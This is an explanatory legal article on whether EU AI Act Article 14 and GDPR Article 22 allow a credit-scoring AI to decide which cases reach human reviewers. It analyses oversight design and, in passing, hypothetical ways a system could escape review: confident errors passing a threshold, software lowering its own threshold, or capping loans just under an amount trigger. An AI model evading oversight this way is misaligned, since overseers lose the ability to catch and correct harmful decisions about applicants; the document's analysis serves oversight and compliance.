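# Whether Human Oversight Laws Permit an AI System to Decide When It Is Overseen

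## How a system triggers its own review, and which laws require oversight

Many organisations let an AI system handle most cases alone and pass the rest to a person. This is called self-triggered review when the system's own output determines which cases the person examines. Some laws require human oversight of certain AI systems, and others restrict decisions that machines make about people without human involvement. Both kinds of law are hard to apply to self-triggered review, because the system being overseen also determines when much of the oversight happens.

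A hypothetical lender receives 10,000 consumer loan applications in a month. Its AI system approves or declines 9,000 of them alone and refers the other 1,000 to staff because its confidence in its own answer is low. Staff decide those 1,000 applications, but nobody at the lender reads the other 9,000. The lender's compliance officer might say that the process has human oversight because staff handle every difficult case. A declined applicant among the 9,000 might reply that no human oversaw their case, and that only the software classed it as easy.

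### From a score to a referral

A loan application lists the applicant's income, debts, payment history and requested sum. The system produces an answer, approve or decline, and a score for how likely that answer is to be right. The software compares the score with a threshold that somebody chose beforehand. If the score reaches the threshold, the system completes the case and the contract or refusal goes out. If the score is lower, the case stops and joins a queue for a human reviewer.

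Suppose the system's output is p, its estimate of the probability that approval is the correct answer. It approves when p is at least 0.5 and declines otherwise, so its confidence in whichever answer it gives is the larger of p and 1 − p. With a threshold of 0.9, the rule is:

refer the case if max(p, 1 − p) < 0.9

The system approves an applicant with p = 0.97 and refuses one with p = 0.04, the latter at a confidence of 0.96. For an applicant with p = 0.70, it leans towards approval, but its confidence of 0.70 is below the 0.9 threshold, so the file goes to a reviewer. The same happens to every applicant with a p between 0.1 and 0.9.

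The threshold therefore controls how many cases staff review. Raising it to 0.95 widens the band of referred cases to everything between 0.05 and 0.95. A lender with enough reviewers for 1,000 files a month may well choose a threshold that yields about 1,000 referrals. It could also drop the fixed threshold and refer the 1,000 cases scored with the least confidence each month, but then an applicant's chance of human review would depend partly on who else applied that month.

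A trigger is a condition that sends a case to a person, and low confidence is only one kind. A lender can also use a trigger based on stakes, for instance by sending every loan above €30,000 to a reviewer however confident the system is. Because the amount is on the application form, staff can predict which cases they will receive, and an auditor can later check that they received them, without examining the model. A trigger based on novelty fires when an application is unlike the system's training data, for example because the applicant earns a living in a way that rarely appears there. A model may return p = 0.99 for an application that resembles nothing in its training data, so a lender that wants people to look at unusual applications needs a separate measure of unusualness, with its own threshold.

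These triggers differ greatly in how much they leave to the system. Under the €30,000 rule, the lender has decided in advance who gets a reviewer, so the system barely triggers its own review (unless it also sets the size of the loan). Under the confidence rule, the lender has set only the 0.9 threshold, and the system's estimate of its own reliability determines which applications get a reviewer. An application that the system gets wrong at a confidence of 0.98 is not sent to one. How often that happens is an empirical question, but the possibility makes the uncertainty trigger the hard case legally.

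### In the loop and on the loop

Discussions of human oversight often distinguish between a human in the loop, without whose contribution no output takes effect, and a human on the loop, who can step in while the system acts by default. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares the first to a gate and the second to a switch. It places the boundary between two similar set-ups. In the first, the computer carries out its suggestion only if a human approves. In the second, it gives the human a limited time to veto the suggestion and goes ahead unless they do. If the human is away, the computer therefore acts only in the second set-up.

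A reviewer must approve decisions on the 1,000 referred loan applications before they take effect. Decisions on the other 9,000 take effect without human review, unless somebody at the lender can see them coming and stop them.

The process as a whole is harder to label. Baum and Laux define a person as in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without them, and on the loop if by default it always produces one without them. A reviewer who sees only referred files meets neither definition across all 10,000 files, because most decisions are made without her and some wait for her. Baum and Laux address this by letting the label depend on how one divides up the process. In their example, a driver has a different role in each of a car's tasks: the car needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too fast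 for anyone to intervene. If a lender's process is divided up this way, its claim to have "a human in the loop" is true for a tenth of its lending.

A person on the loop can also act at different times, and for the 9,000 the timing matters a great deal:

- Someone may be able to stop a decision before it takes effect. This includes a lender that holds each day's decisions overnight so that an officer can look through them, because Baum and Laux count the moment of effect and not the hours elapsed.
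- Someone may read a sample of last week's decisions and adjust the system for next week. That changes future decisions and leaves last week's as they were.
- Someone may set limits and triggers before the system acts and revise them after inspecting what it did. This is anticipatory oversight.

Choosing the threshold of 0.9 could be anticipatory oversight if someone checks the results and can change the threshold. Baum and Laux treat a choice that nobody can revisit during the system's life as ordinary design. If a lender neither monitors nor samples the decisions its system doesn't refer to a person, the threshold may be the only human control those 9,000 applicants get.

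Baum and Laux call someone an overseer only if that person is prepared to monitor the system, and is in a position to do so and to intervene where that would substantially reduce the risks it creates. A reviewer in the right position who clicks "approve" on every file is in the loop but is not overseeing the system. The reviewer and the overseer may be different people, with the reviewer deciding individual files and the overseer checking, among other things, whether the right files are arriving. One person can do both jobs, but the paper warns that this creates role conflicts and invites automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

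### Two families of law

The first group of laws requires that people be able to oversee a system. The main one is Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. This duty applies to the system as a whole, so it would cover the lender's software even in a month when the software referred nobody.

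The second family of laws restricts solely automated decisions, which are decisions about people in which no person takes a meaningful part. The best-known example is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, and Britain and California have similar rules. These laws apply to each decision separately, so the lender has to account for every case. The 9,000 cases that the system doesn't refer to a reviewer are solely automated, while the 1,000 it refers count as such only if the reviewer's part is a formality.

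Because one family of laws applies to the system and the other to individual decisions, a lender can do well under one and badly under the other. If it employs trained staff who follow the stream of decisions, understand the system's weaknesses and can halt it at any moment, it may have real oversight of the system, but most of the 9,000 applicants would still get a decision in which no person took part. If the lender instead scrapped referral and had a clerk sign off all 10,000 files at ten seconds each, a person would take part in every decision but there would be hardly any oversight.

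Baum and Laux draw much the same contrast. They argue that the test in Article 22, as worded, is whether a human was present in the chain of decision, while the test in Article 14 is whether the human was effective. They conclude that a well-run arrangement with people on the loop may protect applicants better than the in-the-loop arrangement that Article 22 seems to require. Their argument rests on the wording alone, and regulators and courts may well refuse to count the ten-second signature as human involvement. The lender must also still comply with both laws, so good oversight of the system does not excuse an unlawful decision about a person. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, restates that the Act leaves the GDPR unaffected, with two exceptions.

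### Providers, deployers and high-risk systems

The AI Act divides its duties mainly between providers and deployers. Under the Article 3 definitions, as reproduced by Germany's federal network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. If the lender buys its scoring software, the software company is the provider and the lender is the deployer. A lender that builds the software itself and puts it into service under its own name is both.

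Under Article 14, the provider acts first, either building oversight measures into the system or identifying measures for the deployer to carry out. In a typical sale, the vendor would supply the referral mechanism and the lender would staff the queue. Either party could control the threshold. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a deployer can also take on a provider's obligations after the sale if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or makes a substantial modification to one (roughly, an unplanned later change that affects its compliance or alters its purpose).

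Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, and an AI system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. The first is through the EU product laws listed in Annex I of the Act, which cover medical devices among other products. A system is high-risk if it is a product under those laws, or a safety component of one, and the product must be assessed by a third party. The second is through Annex III, which lists particular uses in eight areas, including employment, law enforcement and access to essential services.

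Consumer lending is covered by the second route. Annex III includes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit scores, and the European Commission gives consumer credit and mortgages as examples. Under the draft guidelines, the same software would fall outside the category if the lender used it only to assess companies, or only for leisure and travel loans, which the Commission does not regard as essential. Tools mainly intended to detect financial fraud are also excluded.

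Under the draft guidelines, the lender could not avoid the high-risk category by pointing to its human reviewers. Classification depends on the provider's intended purpose for the system, and human involvement "has no effect" on it. The Act does exempt some systems that perform only narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, and the role people play can help a provider show that its system is one of them, but the exemption never covers a system that profiles people. A lender that referred all 10,000 applications to reviewers would still have a high-risk system if the system scored every applicant first.

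Selling the scoring model and the referral mechanism as separate products would not help either. The European Commission treats several AI systems as one when they work together and their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual. It extends this principle to AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal through a series of linked actions. A system may be high-risk even when its main output is the referral. The Commission's *Essential Services* page describes software that flags benefit applications for possible irregularities or fraud, after which a human case handler takes over. The Commission classes this software as high-risk because the flag determines who faces further scrutiny, delay or refusal.

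All of this is the European Commission's reading, in draft guidelines it published for consultation in May 2026. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission notes that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### When Article 14 takes effect

Article 14 is law but does not yet apply. The Act originally set a starting date of 2 August 2026 for high-risk systems under Annex III, and a year later for those under Annex I. Technical standards and the national authorities that were to enforce the rules were both behind schedule, so in July 2026 the European Union postponed the dates through the amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems, including the lender's, and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I systems. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation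 of the EU AI Act* gives the same two dates.

Enforcement of the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, prohibited practices, transparency and AI literacy began on 2 August 2026. But no authority can yet penalise a lender for failing to comply with Article 14, so any account of what the article requires must rely mainly on its text and on scholars' interpretations. The European Commission has announced further guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems, which should help, though they will not bind the courts.

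Some systems will stay outside Article 14 even after the new dates. The European Union kept an exemption for high-risk systems that are already on the market or in service when the rules start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. The exemption covers a type and model, so if a vendor lawfully sells one copy of its scoring software in November 2027, later copies of the same unchanged model are also exempt. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed.

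For a private lender the exemption could last for years, which makes the threshold unexpectedly important. If moving it from 0.9 to 0.8 is a significant change of design, a lender that halves its review queue this way makes its system subject to all of Article 14. The lender can cut human review as far as it likes and keep the exemption if the threshold is an ordinary setting. The amending regulation's recital refers only to "any significant change to the design", so either reading is arguable.

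Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, has applied since 2018, so the lender's 9,000 unreferred decisions must already comply with it.

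## What "effective oversight" means in Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system, and it lists what they must be able to do. It does not require a person to look at every decision the system makes. A lender whose software passes uncertain applications to staff therefore meets part of the requirement. On the most plausible reading, somebody at the lender must also be able to find and correct mistakes among the other 9,000 applications, which the software does not pass to staff, although no court has yet ruled on the question.

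### What people must be able to do

Article 14(1) requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can effectively oversee them during use. Under Article 14(2), this oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in intended use and in misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. The article gives particular weight to risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and data. A wrong refusal issued at high confidence is one such risk, because neither the accuracy testing nor the threshold has caught it.

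Article 14(4) lists five abilities. In the text that the European Commission publishes, the people in charge of oversight must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- (a) understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so that they can detect and address anomalies and unexpected performance;
- (b) remain aware of automation bias;
- (c) interpret the system's output correctly;
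- (d) decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene in the system's operation, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state.

The provider must supply a system that makes these five things possible. The lender has its own duties under Article 26. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (Article 26(2)) and monitor the system's operation on the basis of the provider's instructions (Article 26(5)).

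Neither paragraph plainly orders the lender to exercise oversight. In *Human oversight of AI systems*, published by In Principle, the lawyer Krzysztof Wojdyło calls this an essential defect of the Act, since a deployer could argue that it has to choose qualified people only if it decides to have oversight. He rejects that argument because Article 26(1) obliges deployers to follow the provider's instructions, and Article 13 obliges providers to describe the oversight measures in those instructions, so the deployer has to apply the measures. A lender that only staffs the referral queue is therefore in breach if the vendor's instructions call for a monthly sample of unreferred decisions.

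### The five abilities and the 10,000 applications

The comparison is easier with invented figures. Suppose the system's average confidence in the 9,000 answers it does not refer to a person is 0.97, and its confidence scores are accurate, so about 270 of the answers are wrong. Suppose also that 45 of these errors occur because an employer changed the layout of its payslips, and the software misreads them and refuses the applicants with high confidence.

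Staff who work through the 1,000 referred files soon learn where the system is unsure, which helps with ability (a), and they will notice if one type of application keeps arriving. They will not see any of the 45 payslip cases. Somebody could find those through complaints, for instance, or a jump in refusals among one firm's employees, or by reading a random sample. A sample of 100 of the 9,000 files has about a 40% chance of including at least one of the 45, and a sample of 300 about 78%, though the reader still has to spot the mistake. The lender can monitor its unreferred cases at moderate cost, but it must do so outside the referral queue.

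The wording on automation bias, ability (b), is aimed especially at systems that give people information or recommendations for their own decisions. That fits the referred files, where a reviewer who sees that the software leans towards approval may go along with it. In an unreferred file, no individual relies on the system's answer, but the lender as a whole relies on the confidence score. An overseer who takes a short queue as proof that the system is working well is also over-relying on that score. Article 14(4)(b) is probably broad enough to cover such over-reliance, provided the confidence score counts as part of the system's "output".

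Ability (c), interpreting the output, requires different knowledge for the two groups. A reviewer needs to know that p = 0.70 is the estimated probability that approval is the right answer, not, for example, that the applicant will repay. For the unreferred cases, the overseer needs to know that a threshold of 0.9 allows up to one error in ten even when the scores are accurate. An overseer who takes "high confidence" to mean "correct" will not look for the 270.

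The reviewer has ability (d) in full for the referred files, because nothing happens until the reviewer decides. For the other files, nobody can override the system's answer before it goes out unless the lender delays its decisions. The lender can reverse a refusal afterwards by offering the loan, but the applicant may have already borrowed elsewhere on worse terms. Reversing an approval is harder, because by then there is a contract and the money may be gone.

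The stop function, ability (e), works for both groups. In a safe state, the software would complete no applications, and all of them would wait for staff. A lender can install such a switch without reading any files, but the person in charge of it needs a reason to use it. In the payslip example, that reason would have to come from monitoring the unreferred cases.

### The argument that referral is enough

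The case for self-triggered review starts from the wording of Article 14, which, as *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) puts it, requires that a human be able to override the system but not that one be present. Wojdyło likewise finds no general duty to put a person into each decision. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) is stricter. The first question under Article 14(1) in its checklist for hiring software is whether a human remains in control of individual decisions, whereas Article 14(1) itself is about overseeing the system. The premise is therefore sound, but if the Act requires an ability to override, the lender still has to show that someone has this ability over the 9,000.

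A second premise is that Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to be commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Since reviewers' time is limited, spending it on the doubtful cases seems commensurate. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) gives this some support. It reads Article 14 as requiring oversight of AI agents to be graduated and chosen case by case, though it finds no existing enforcement software that achieves this.

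But doubt is only one component of risk. A system might score a €2,000 loan application at a confidence of 0.88 and a €60,000 application at 0.91. If the harm from a wrong answer grows in proportion to the sum, the expected harm is 0.12 × 2,000 = 240 for the small loan and 0.09 × 60,000 = 5,400 for the large one. Yet with a threshold of 0.9, only the small one goes to a person. Autonomy is also a reason to review the large loan, because the system has the most autonomy in the cases it completes alone. A lender that relies on the word "commensurate" would therefore need a trigger that also depends on the stakes, or some other check on large loans.

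The defenders' last premise is that Article 14(4) grants the five abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". Wojdyło reads "proportionate" as referring to a measure's intensity and "appropriate" as referring to its fit with the system. On this view, a provider may let people check a low-risk system at intervals rather than continuously, which would allow monthly sampling at the lender. But he warns against using the phrase to drop a measure altogether, and he sets a minimum of actual human oversight, the power to halt the system, and the possibility of preventing or reversing undesirable effects. He also accepts that some fast systems will have to become slower. *AI Agents Under EU Law* ties the phrase to the findings of the provider's risk management process, so a vendor relying on it should be able to show which finding justified leaving 9,000 decisions unread.

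The most developed defence of treating thresholds as oversight is *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026). It describes an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence and handles dozens of items an hour. If she approved each message, she would lose the benefit of having the agent. Instead, she writes down rules, values and conditions for escalation, which can include uncertainty thresholds. The agent acts within them, and she later inspects what it did and revises them. According to the paper, inspection serves ability (a) in Article 14(4), the thresholds and hand-offs help with (d) and (e), and the arrangement is compatible with the article.

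This helps the lender only if it carries out the inspections. Reading only the files referred to it would implement half of what Baum and colleagues propose. In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent declines students' requests for supervision as routine, low-priority items. An uncertainty threshold would not stop the agent because it is not in doubt about any of the requests, and the research leader discovers the problem only by looking at the pattern. Baum and colleagues class skipped or careless inspection as a failure of oversight, and concede that documented rules and regular reviews can create an illusion of control.

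*SARC* (2026) encodes Article 14 as a set of declared triggers for an agent that places purchase orders. Orders of €50,000 or more go to a group of procurement managers, with a 600-second window. Smaller orders do not fire this trigger, so the design gives the managers a real power to override only large orders. It also logs each step, so a company could check the records for faults in smaller orders.

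### The argument that referral is not enough alone

The opposing argument is that referral by itself fails Article 14, because overseers must be able to detect anomalies and to override the system in any particular situation. Someone who sees only referred cases can do neither for the cases that are not referred.

The part about anomalies is hard to rebut, because ability (a) concerns the system's operation, and nine-tenths of that operation at the lender happens outside the queue. A growing queue can reveal faults that lower the system's confidence, such as those that arise when it starts to meet unfamiliar applications, but it can't reveal errors the system makes with confidence, such as the misread payslips.

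The part about overriding depends on what "in any particular situation" means. It could mean that a person must be able to consider each decision before it takes effect, or only that there is no type of case in which the system's answer is final, so later correction is enough. Wojdyło asks whether the right to reverse an output is a separate requirement. If it were, the Act would in effect ban systems with irreversible outputs, including many in critical infrastructure and medicine. He considers that implausible and concludes that the provision offers alternatives. If an output is reversible, people may correct it afterwards and may even review only the decisions that affected people challenge, though he recommends periodically testing others. If it is irreversible, a person must be able to examine every case beforehand.

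He illustrates the strict rule with software that watches several thousand students during an exam and removes those it suspects of cheating. A student cannot get the lost exam back, so the overseer must see each proposed removal in time to prevent it. On this reading, a confidence trigger would be unlawful because the system would carry out its most confident removals without human review.

Loans fall between the exam and a decision that can be undone without harm. If the software wrongly refuses a small consumer loan, the lender can usually correct the mistake a week later, but an applicant wrongly refused a mortgage may have lost the house to another buyer by then. The same lender's referral rule could therefore satisfy Article 14(4)(d) for one product and fail it for the other. Wojdyło presents his view as one possible interpretation, but it has the advantage of giving effect to every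 word in the provision without banning whole classes of technology.

The argument also assumes that the person who sees only referred cases is the sole overseer. The Act does not require this, and it refers to "natural persons" in the plural. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes oversight shared by a domain expert who reviews borderline cases, developers who analyse the system's behaviour over time, and a compliance officer who watches how frontline operators and developers communicate. The argument therefore applies to a lender whose only overseers review referred cases, but not to one that also employs somebody with access to the unreferred decisions and the authority to reopen them.

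### Who decides whether to intervene

*Recital 73* in the Act's preamble, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, calls it essential, "as appropriate", that high-risk systems include mechanisms to guide and inform the overseer, so that this person can make informed decisions "if, when and how to intervene". Under this wording, the human makes the choice using information the mechanism supplies.

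A low-confidence flag is such a mechanism as long as the overseer can also act on files that are not flagged. If she can open only flagged files, the system's score has already determined that she will not intervene in the rest. The lender might answer that a person made that decision by choosing 0.9 as the threshold. That answer has some force if the person knew how often the system errs above 0.9 and keeps checking, but without those figures the choice was hardly informed.

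Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties by themselves, and this one is qualified by "as appropriate". It still counts against the view that a system may decide on its own which cases its overseer sees.

### Why a reviewer is not automatically an overseer

Baum and Laux reach a similar conclusion by distinguishing a gate (a person in the loop) from a switch (a person on the loop). They hold that oversight under the Act is always a switch. A reviewer whose approval the process needs is part of that process, so she is not watching it from outside, however well she does her job.

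Selective referral as a whole fits neither label, and dividing the process into parts, as Baum and Laux do with the car and its driver, helps less here. Lane changes and route planning are different tasks, so the driver knows beforehand which of them needs her. The lender's applications all belong to the same task, and nobody knows which will be referred until the system has scored them. The sorting can be treated as a separate process whose outputs are "refer" and "complete". That process doesn't require a person, so under Baum and Laux's definitions a human could only be on the loop. The lender's overseer would need to watch the sorting and be able to change it.

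Timing limits what such an overseer can do. Weekly sampling supports ability (a), but it can meet (d) for last week's applicants only if the lender is willing to reopen their cases. Baum and Laux recommend layers of oversight, in which one person follows individual decisions, another studies patterns across them, and a third checks compliance.

Research on courts offers some support for this. In *Judges-in-the-loop*, Banks (2026) considers judges who review every output of a decision support system and decide whether to follow it. She finds that overseeing the system is too big a task for those judges alone. Reviewers who see only a tenth of the outputs are in a weaker position to oversee a system.

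The claim that oversight is always on the loop may still be too strong as a reading of the Act. Baum and Laux say they do not aim to explain the Act's own terms, and Article 14 uses neither "in the loop" nor "on the loop". One of its paragraphs even requires oversight measures to provide a gate.

### Remote biometric identification

Article 14(5) covers systems for remote biometric identification, such as cameras that match faces in a crowd against a database. Before the deployer acts or makes a decision based on a match, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must each verify and confirm it. The system has no influence over whether this happens, so a match at a confidence of 0.999 needs the same two confirmations as a match at 0.7. Under Recital 73, the two people may come from one organisation or several, one of them may be the system's operator, and it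 can be sufficient for the system to record their checks automatically in its logs.

Article 14(5) covers only identifications on which the deployer acts. If the software fails to recognise somebody who is in the database, there is no match to confirm, so the article does not require anyone to check the result.

The two-person check does not apply to systems used in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats the check as disproportionate. The exemption must come from the law, so a police force cannot exempt itself because it finds the check inconvenient. The requirement to give overseers the five abilities in Article 14(4) still applies to exempt systems.

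Both sides of the argument about referral can use Article 14(5). In it, the legislators expressly required human review of each output for one narrow category, which makes it difficult to read the same requirement into the general rule. But the paragraph applies "in addition" to the ordinary oversight measures, so we cannot infer from it how light those measures may be.

### Fink's reading and the Spanish guideline

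Melanie Fink, a professor of European law, wrote the chapter on Article 14 in a commentary on the Act published in May 2026. According to Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026), she organises the requirements around three markers of effective oversight: the overseer's authority, their understanding of the system, and their working environment. At the lender, authority would include the power to reopen any of the 9,000 decisions without waiting for a referral. The overseer would also need to understand how the system fails when it is confident, and have enough time each week to check its decisions.

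In a podcast summarised by Leiden University, Fink notes that humans are not good at double-checking the accuracy of algorithmic results, which is much of what reviewers of referred cases have to do. She thinks humans are better at giving affected individuals a hearing. If the software itself triggers review, an applicant it refuses at a confidence of 0.96 gets no hearing, so a right to ask for a person might help the 9,000 more than a slightly higher threshold would.

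Guidance from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, is stricter than the text of Article 14. Its guideline on human oversight, revised in December 2025, distinguishes three levels (AESIA, 2025). A "human in command" bears ultimate responsibility and should always exist. A human in the loop intervenes in every action before it takes effect, and AESIA says this level is usually recommended for high-risk uses, even when there are many actions. A human on the loop can reverse fully automated actions afterwards. AESIA does not particularly recommend this level for high-risk uses because the harm to fundamental rights may be hard to undo.

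None of these levels describes a system that stops for a person only in some cases. The lender's 9,000 unreferred decisions would fall under the discouraged third level. In AESIA's example of a system that proposes financial aid for families, a public official must validate each proposal because of its impact and because the decisions are not urgent. Both reasons also apply to most consumer loans.

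Some of the apparent opposition between AESIA and Baum and Laux comes from defining "on the loop" differently. AESIA includes only people who act after the event, whereas Baum and Laux also include those who can veto a decision before it takes effect. They still disagree about whether someone must approve each decision. AESIA's guideline is not binding, and in it AESIA concedes that human intervention in every decision cycle is often impossible or undesirable. Under the guideline, the deployer chooses the level of oversight, and the provider has to build the mechanisms that each level needs.

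AESIA suggests a "forced error" mode, for test environments only, in which the system deliberately produces wrong outputs to test whether the staff who check its proposals notice. This would also suit self-triggered review well. A lender could plant confident errors among the test cases the system does not refer for review, to learn whether its overseer would ever find them.

### How anyone would test for effectiveness

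That sort of experiment may matter more than the doctrinal arguments. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast it with a checklist, which an auditor uses to confirm that a stop button exists and that staff have been trained. Checklists are cheap, but a lender with a well-staffed queue and no view of the 9,000 might pass one. An empirical test would measure whether overseers detect faulty outputs and override them correctly. It costs more, requires expertise in psychology, and may not carry over from one workplace to another. Langer, Lazar and Baum warn that without concrete standards almost any implementation could count as compliant. A contributor to Verfassungsblog (2025) goes further, arguing that Article 14 presumes almost superhuman overseers and that oversight could become an empty formality.

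Official guidance has not filled the gap. According to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, the European Commission planned to issue guidelines on the high-risk requirements in 2026, but none appear to have come out by early December.

Technical standards are late too. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The standard on logging, transparency and human oversight, prEN 18229-1, is still in development.

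## Who sets the trigger: a designed measure or the system's own judgement

Article 14 also requires the provider to identify oversight measures before it sells the system or puts it into service. A rule that sends every large loan to staff easily meets this requirement. Software that decides case by case when to involve a person meets it less easily, because nobody can list its decisions beforehand.

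### What the provider must identify

Under the European Commission's published text of Article 14(3), the provider can combine measures built into the system, where technically feasible, with measures left to the deployer, and a referral queue usually needs both.

In both cases the vendor must identify the measure before the sale. If the lender's staff think of a new trigger a year later, it may well protect applicants, but the vendor cannot use it to show that the software complied when it was sold.

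The paragraph does not settle how precise the vendor must be. The vendor could tell the lender to "refer uncertain cases to staff", or it could specify a confidence score, a threshold between 0.85 and 0.95, and a monthly check on the errors above that threshold. The second version fits the article better, because measures must be commensurate with the system's risks, and nobody can judge that without a rough idea of which cases a measure will catch. This is an inference, though, and a vendor could argue that the general description is enough.

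### Four versions of the lender's trigger

Saying that "the system decides" when a person looks at a case can mean several things, depending on who writes the condition for referral, what supplies the value it tests (such as a sum of money or a confidence score), and who or what, if anything, can change the condition later. The lender could set up its trigger in four ways, which differ on these points.

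| Trigger | Who makes the choice | Identified in advance? | Can a person inspect and change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount rule: every loan above €30,000 goes to staff | People | Yes, down to the individual case | Yes, both easily |
| Fixed threshold: every case with a confidence below 0.9 goes to staff | People choose 0.9, and the system produces the score | The mechanism and the number, but not the cases | The number easily, the quality of the scores only by testing |
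| Written instruction: a language model reads each file and has orders to ask when unsure | People choose the words, and the model applies them | Only the words | The words easily, their effect only by testing |
| Self-adjusting threshold: the software moves its own threshold | People choose an aim, and the software chooses the number | Only if the provider fixed the method and its limits | Only if the software records each change and lets a person undo it |

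The amount rule is clearly a designed measure if the vendor's documents provide for it. But if the software also sets the size of the loan, it could offer everyone at most €29,900 and never send a file to staff. The lender can prevent this by applying the rule to the amount the applicant requested.

The fixed threshold is also a designed measure, but its effect depends on the model that produces the scores. If a new version of the model gives the same applications higher scores, the same threshold of 0.9 might produce 400 referrals a month instead of 1,000. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), describes a similar problem in an imaginary hospital. One AI system rates each patient's risk before surgery. Another monitors patients on the ward afterwards and uses that rating to set its alarm threshold, which is looser for low-risk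 patients so that staff do not tire of alarms. When the vendor of the first system updates it, the ward system may start to perform worse even though it has not changed. The lender's vendor should therefore tie the 0.9 threshold to a particular version of the model and to a measured error rate.

With the written instruction, the lender replaces the score with a sentence such as "ask a colleague if you are unsure about the applicant's income". A person wrote the sentence, and the vendor may have identified it before the sale, but nobody has defined which files count as "unsure". The model's output determines that each time, which makes the trigger hard to audit. With the fixed threshold, an auditor can take a file with a score of 0.88 and check that it reached the queue, but the instruction gives her no separate number to check. If a doubtful file went through without review, she cannot tell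 from that file alone whether the trigger failed or the model registered no doubt. She would have to test in bulk, for instance by submitting 200 applications with contradictory payslips and counting how many come back with a question, and repeat the test whenever the sentence changed.

Whether such an instruction is a measure under Article 14(3) is arguable. The vendor did identify it and build it in, but unless the vendor can show how often the model acts on it, the instruction is little more than a statement of what the vendor wants the model to do. It probably counts only when test results support it. This is compatible with advice from Spain's AESIA that the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more demanding the checks and governance around it should be.

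Lenders have ordinary reasons to want a self-adjusting threshold. It can match the queue to the number of reviewers on duty, or let the software take on more work as it proves reliable. Suppose the software lowers the threshold by 0.01 after every month in which reviewers agreed with its provisional answer on at least 80% of the referred files. After ten such months, the threshold has fallen from 0.90 to 0.80, a figure nobody at the lender chose, and an answer can go out unread with a one-in-five chance of being wrong.

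The adjustment rule in this example also has a serious flaw. It sends fewer files to reviewers who agree with the system 80% of the time, even though they are probably deferring to it too much. Referred files have confidences between 0.5 and 0.9, so if the scores are accurate and the files are spread evenly over that range, the system's leaning is right in only about 70% of them.

### Constraints the system cannot override

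Under Recital 73, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, oversight measures should guarantee, where appropriate, that the system has built-in operational constraints that "cannot be overridden by the system itself" and that it responds to its human operator. A recital creates no duty, but given this one, it would be odd to read Article 14(3) as accepting a safeguard that the system can switch off.

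The amount rule and the fixed threshold can meet this standard easily. Ordinary code, separate from the model, compares two numbers and holds the file until a reviewer releases it. The model cannot skip the queue, but it can still pass the threshold with a mistakenly high score, even when the constraint works as designed. Recital 73 therefore helps against a system that bypasses a rule, but very little against one that gives it a wrong number.

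The written instruction is not a constraint in the recital's sense. If the model does not follow it, or does not register doubt when it should, the contract goes out because no other part of the software stops it.

A threshold that the software can move without limit fails most clearly, because the system controls the setting that is supposed to restrain it. The vendor could fix this by adding a floor of 0.85 as the actual constraint. The software could move the threshold freely above the floor, but separate code would reject any lower value, and only a named employee could change the floor.

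### When a moving threshold makes a new system

Limits of this kind matter for another reason. A large enough change to a high-risk system makes it a new system in law.

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider carries out a conformity assessment, which is a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, the vendor of a credit-scoring system does this itself, with no outside body involved. (The July 2026 amendments also touched Article 43, and the page does not yet include them.) Article 3(23) then defines a substantial modification by comparison with that first assessment. As CERRE sets out the definition, a change is a substantial modification if:

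- it comes after the system has gone on the market or into service;
- the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment; and
- it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, which include Article 14, or modifies the intended purpose that the provider assessed.

Under Article 43(4), a substantially modified system needs a new assessment, even if only its current deployer will keep using it. If the lender made the change, it has to do the assessment as the new provider. This may be less work than it sounds, because CERRE points to the Commission's general guide to EU product rules, under which nobody has to repeat tests on aspects that the modification doesn't affect.

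A vendor can avoid much of this by planning ahead. Article 3(23) already excludes foreseen changes. For systems that continue to learn after the sale, Article 43(4) adds that changes do not count if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page describes such learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out" and requires the provider to have assessed the changes at the outset.

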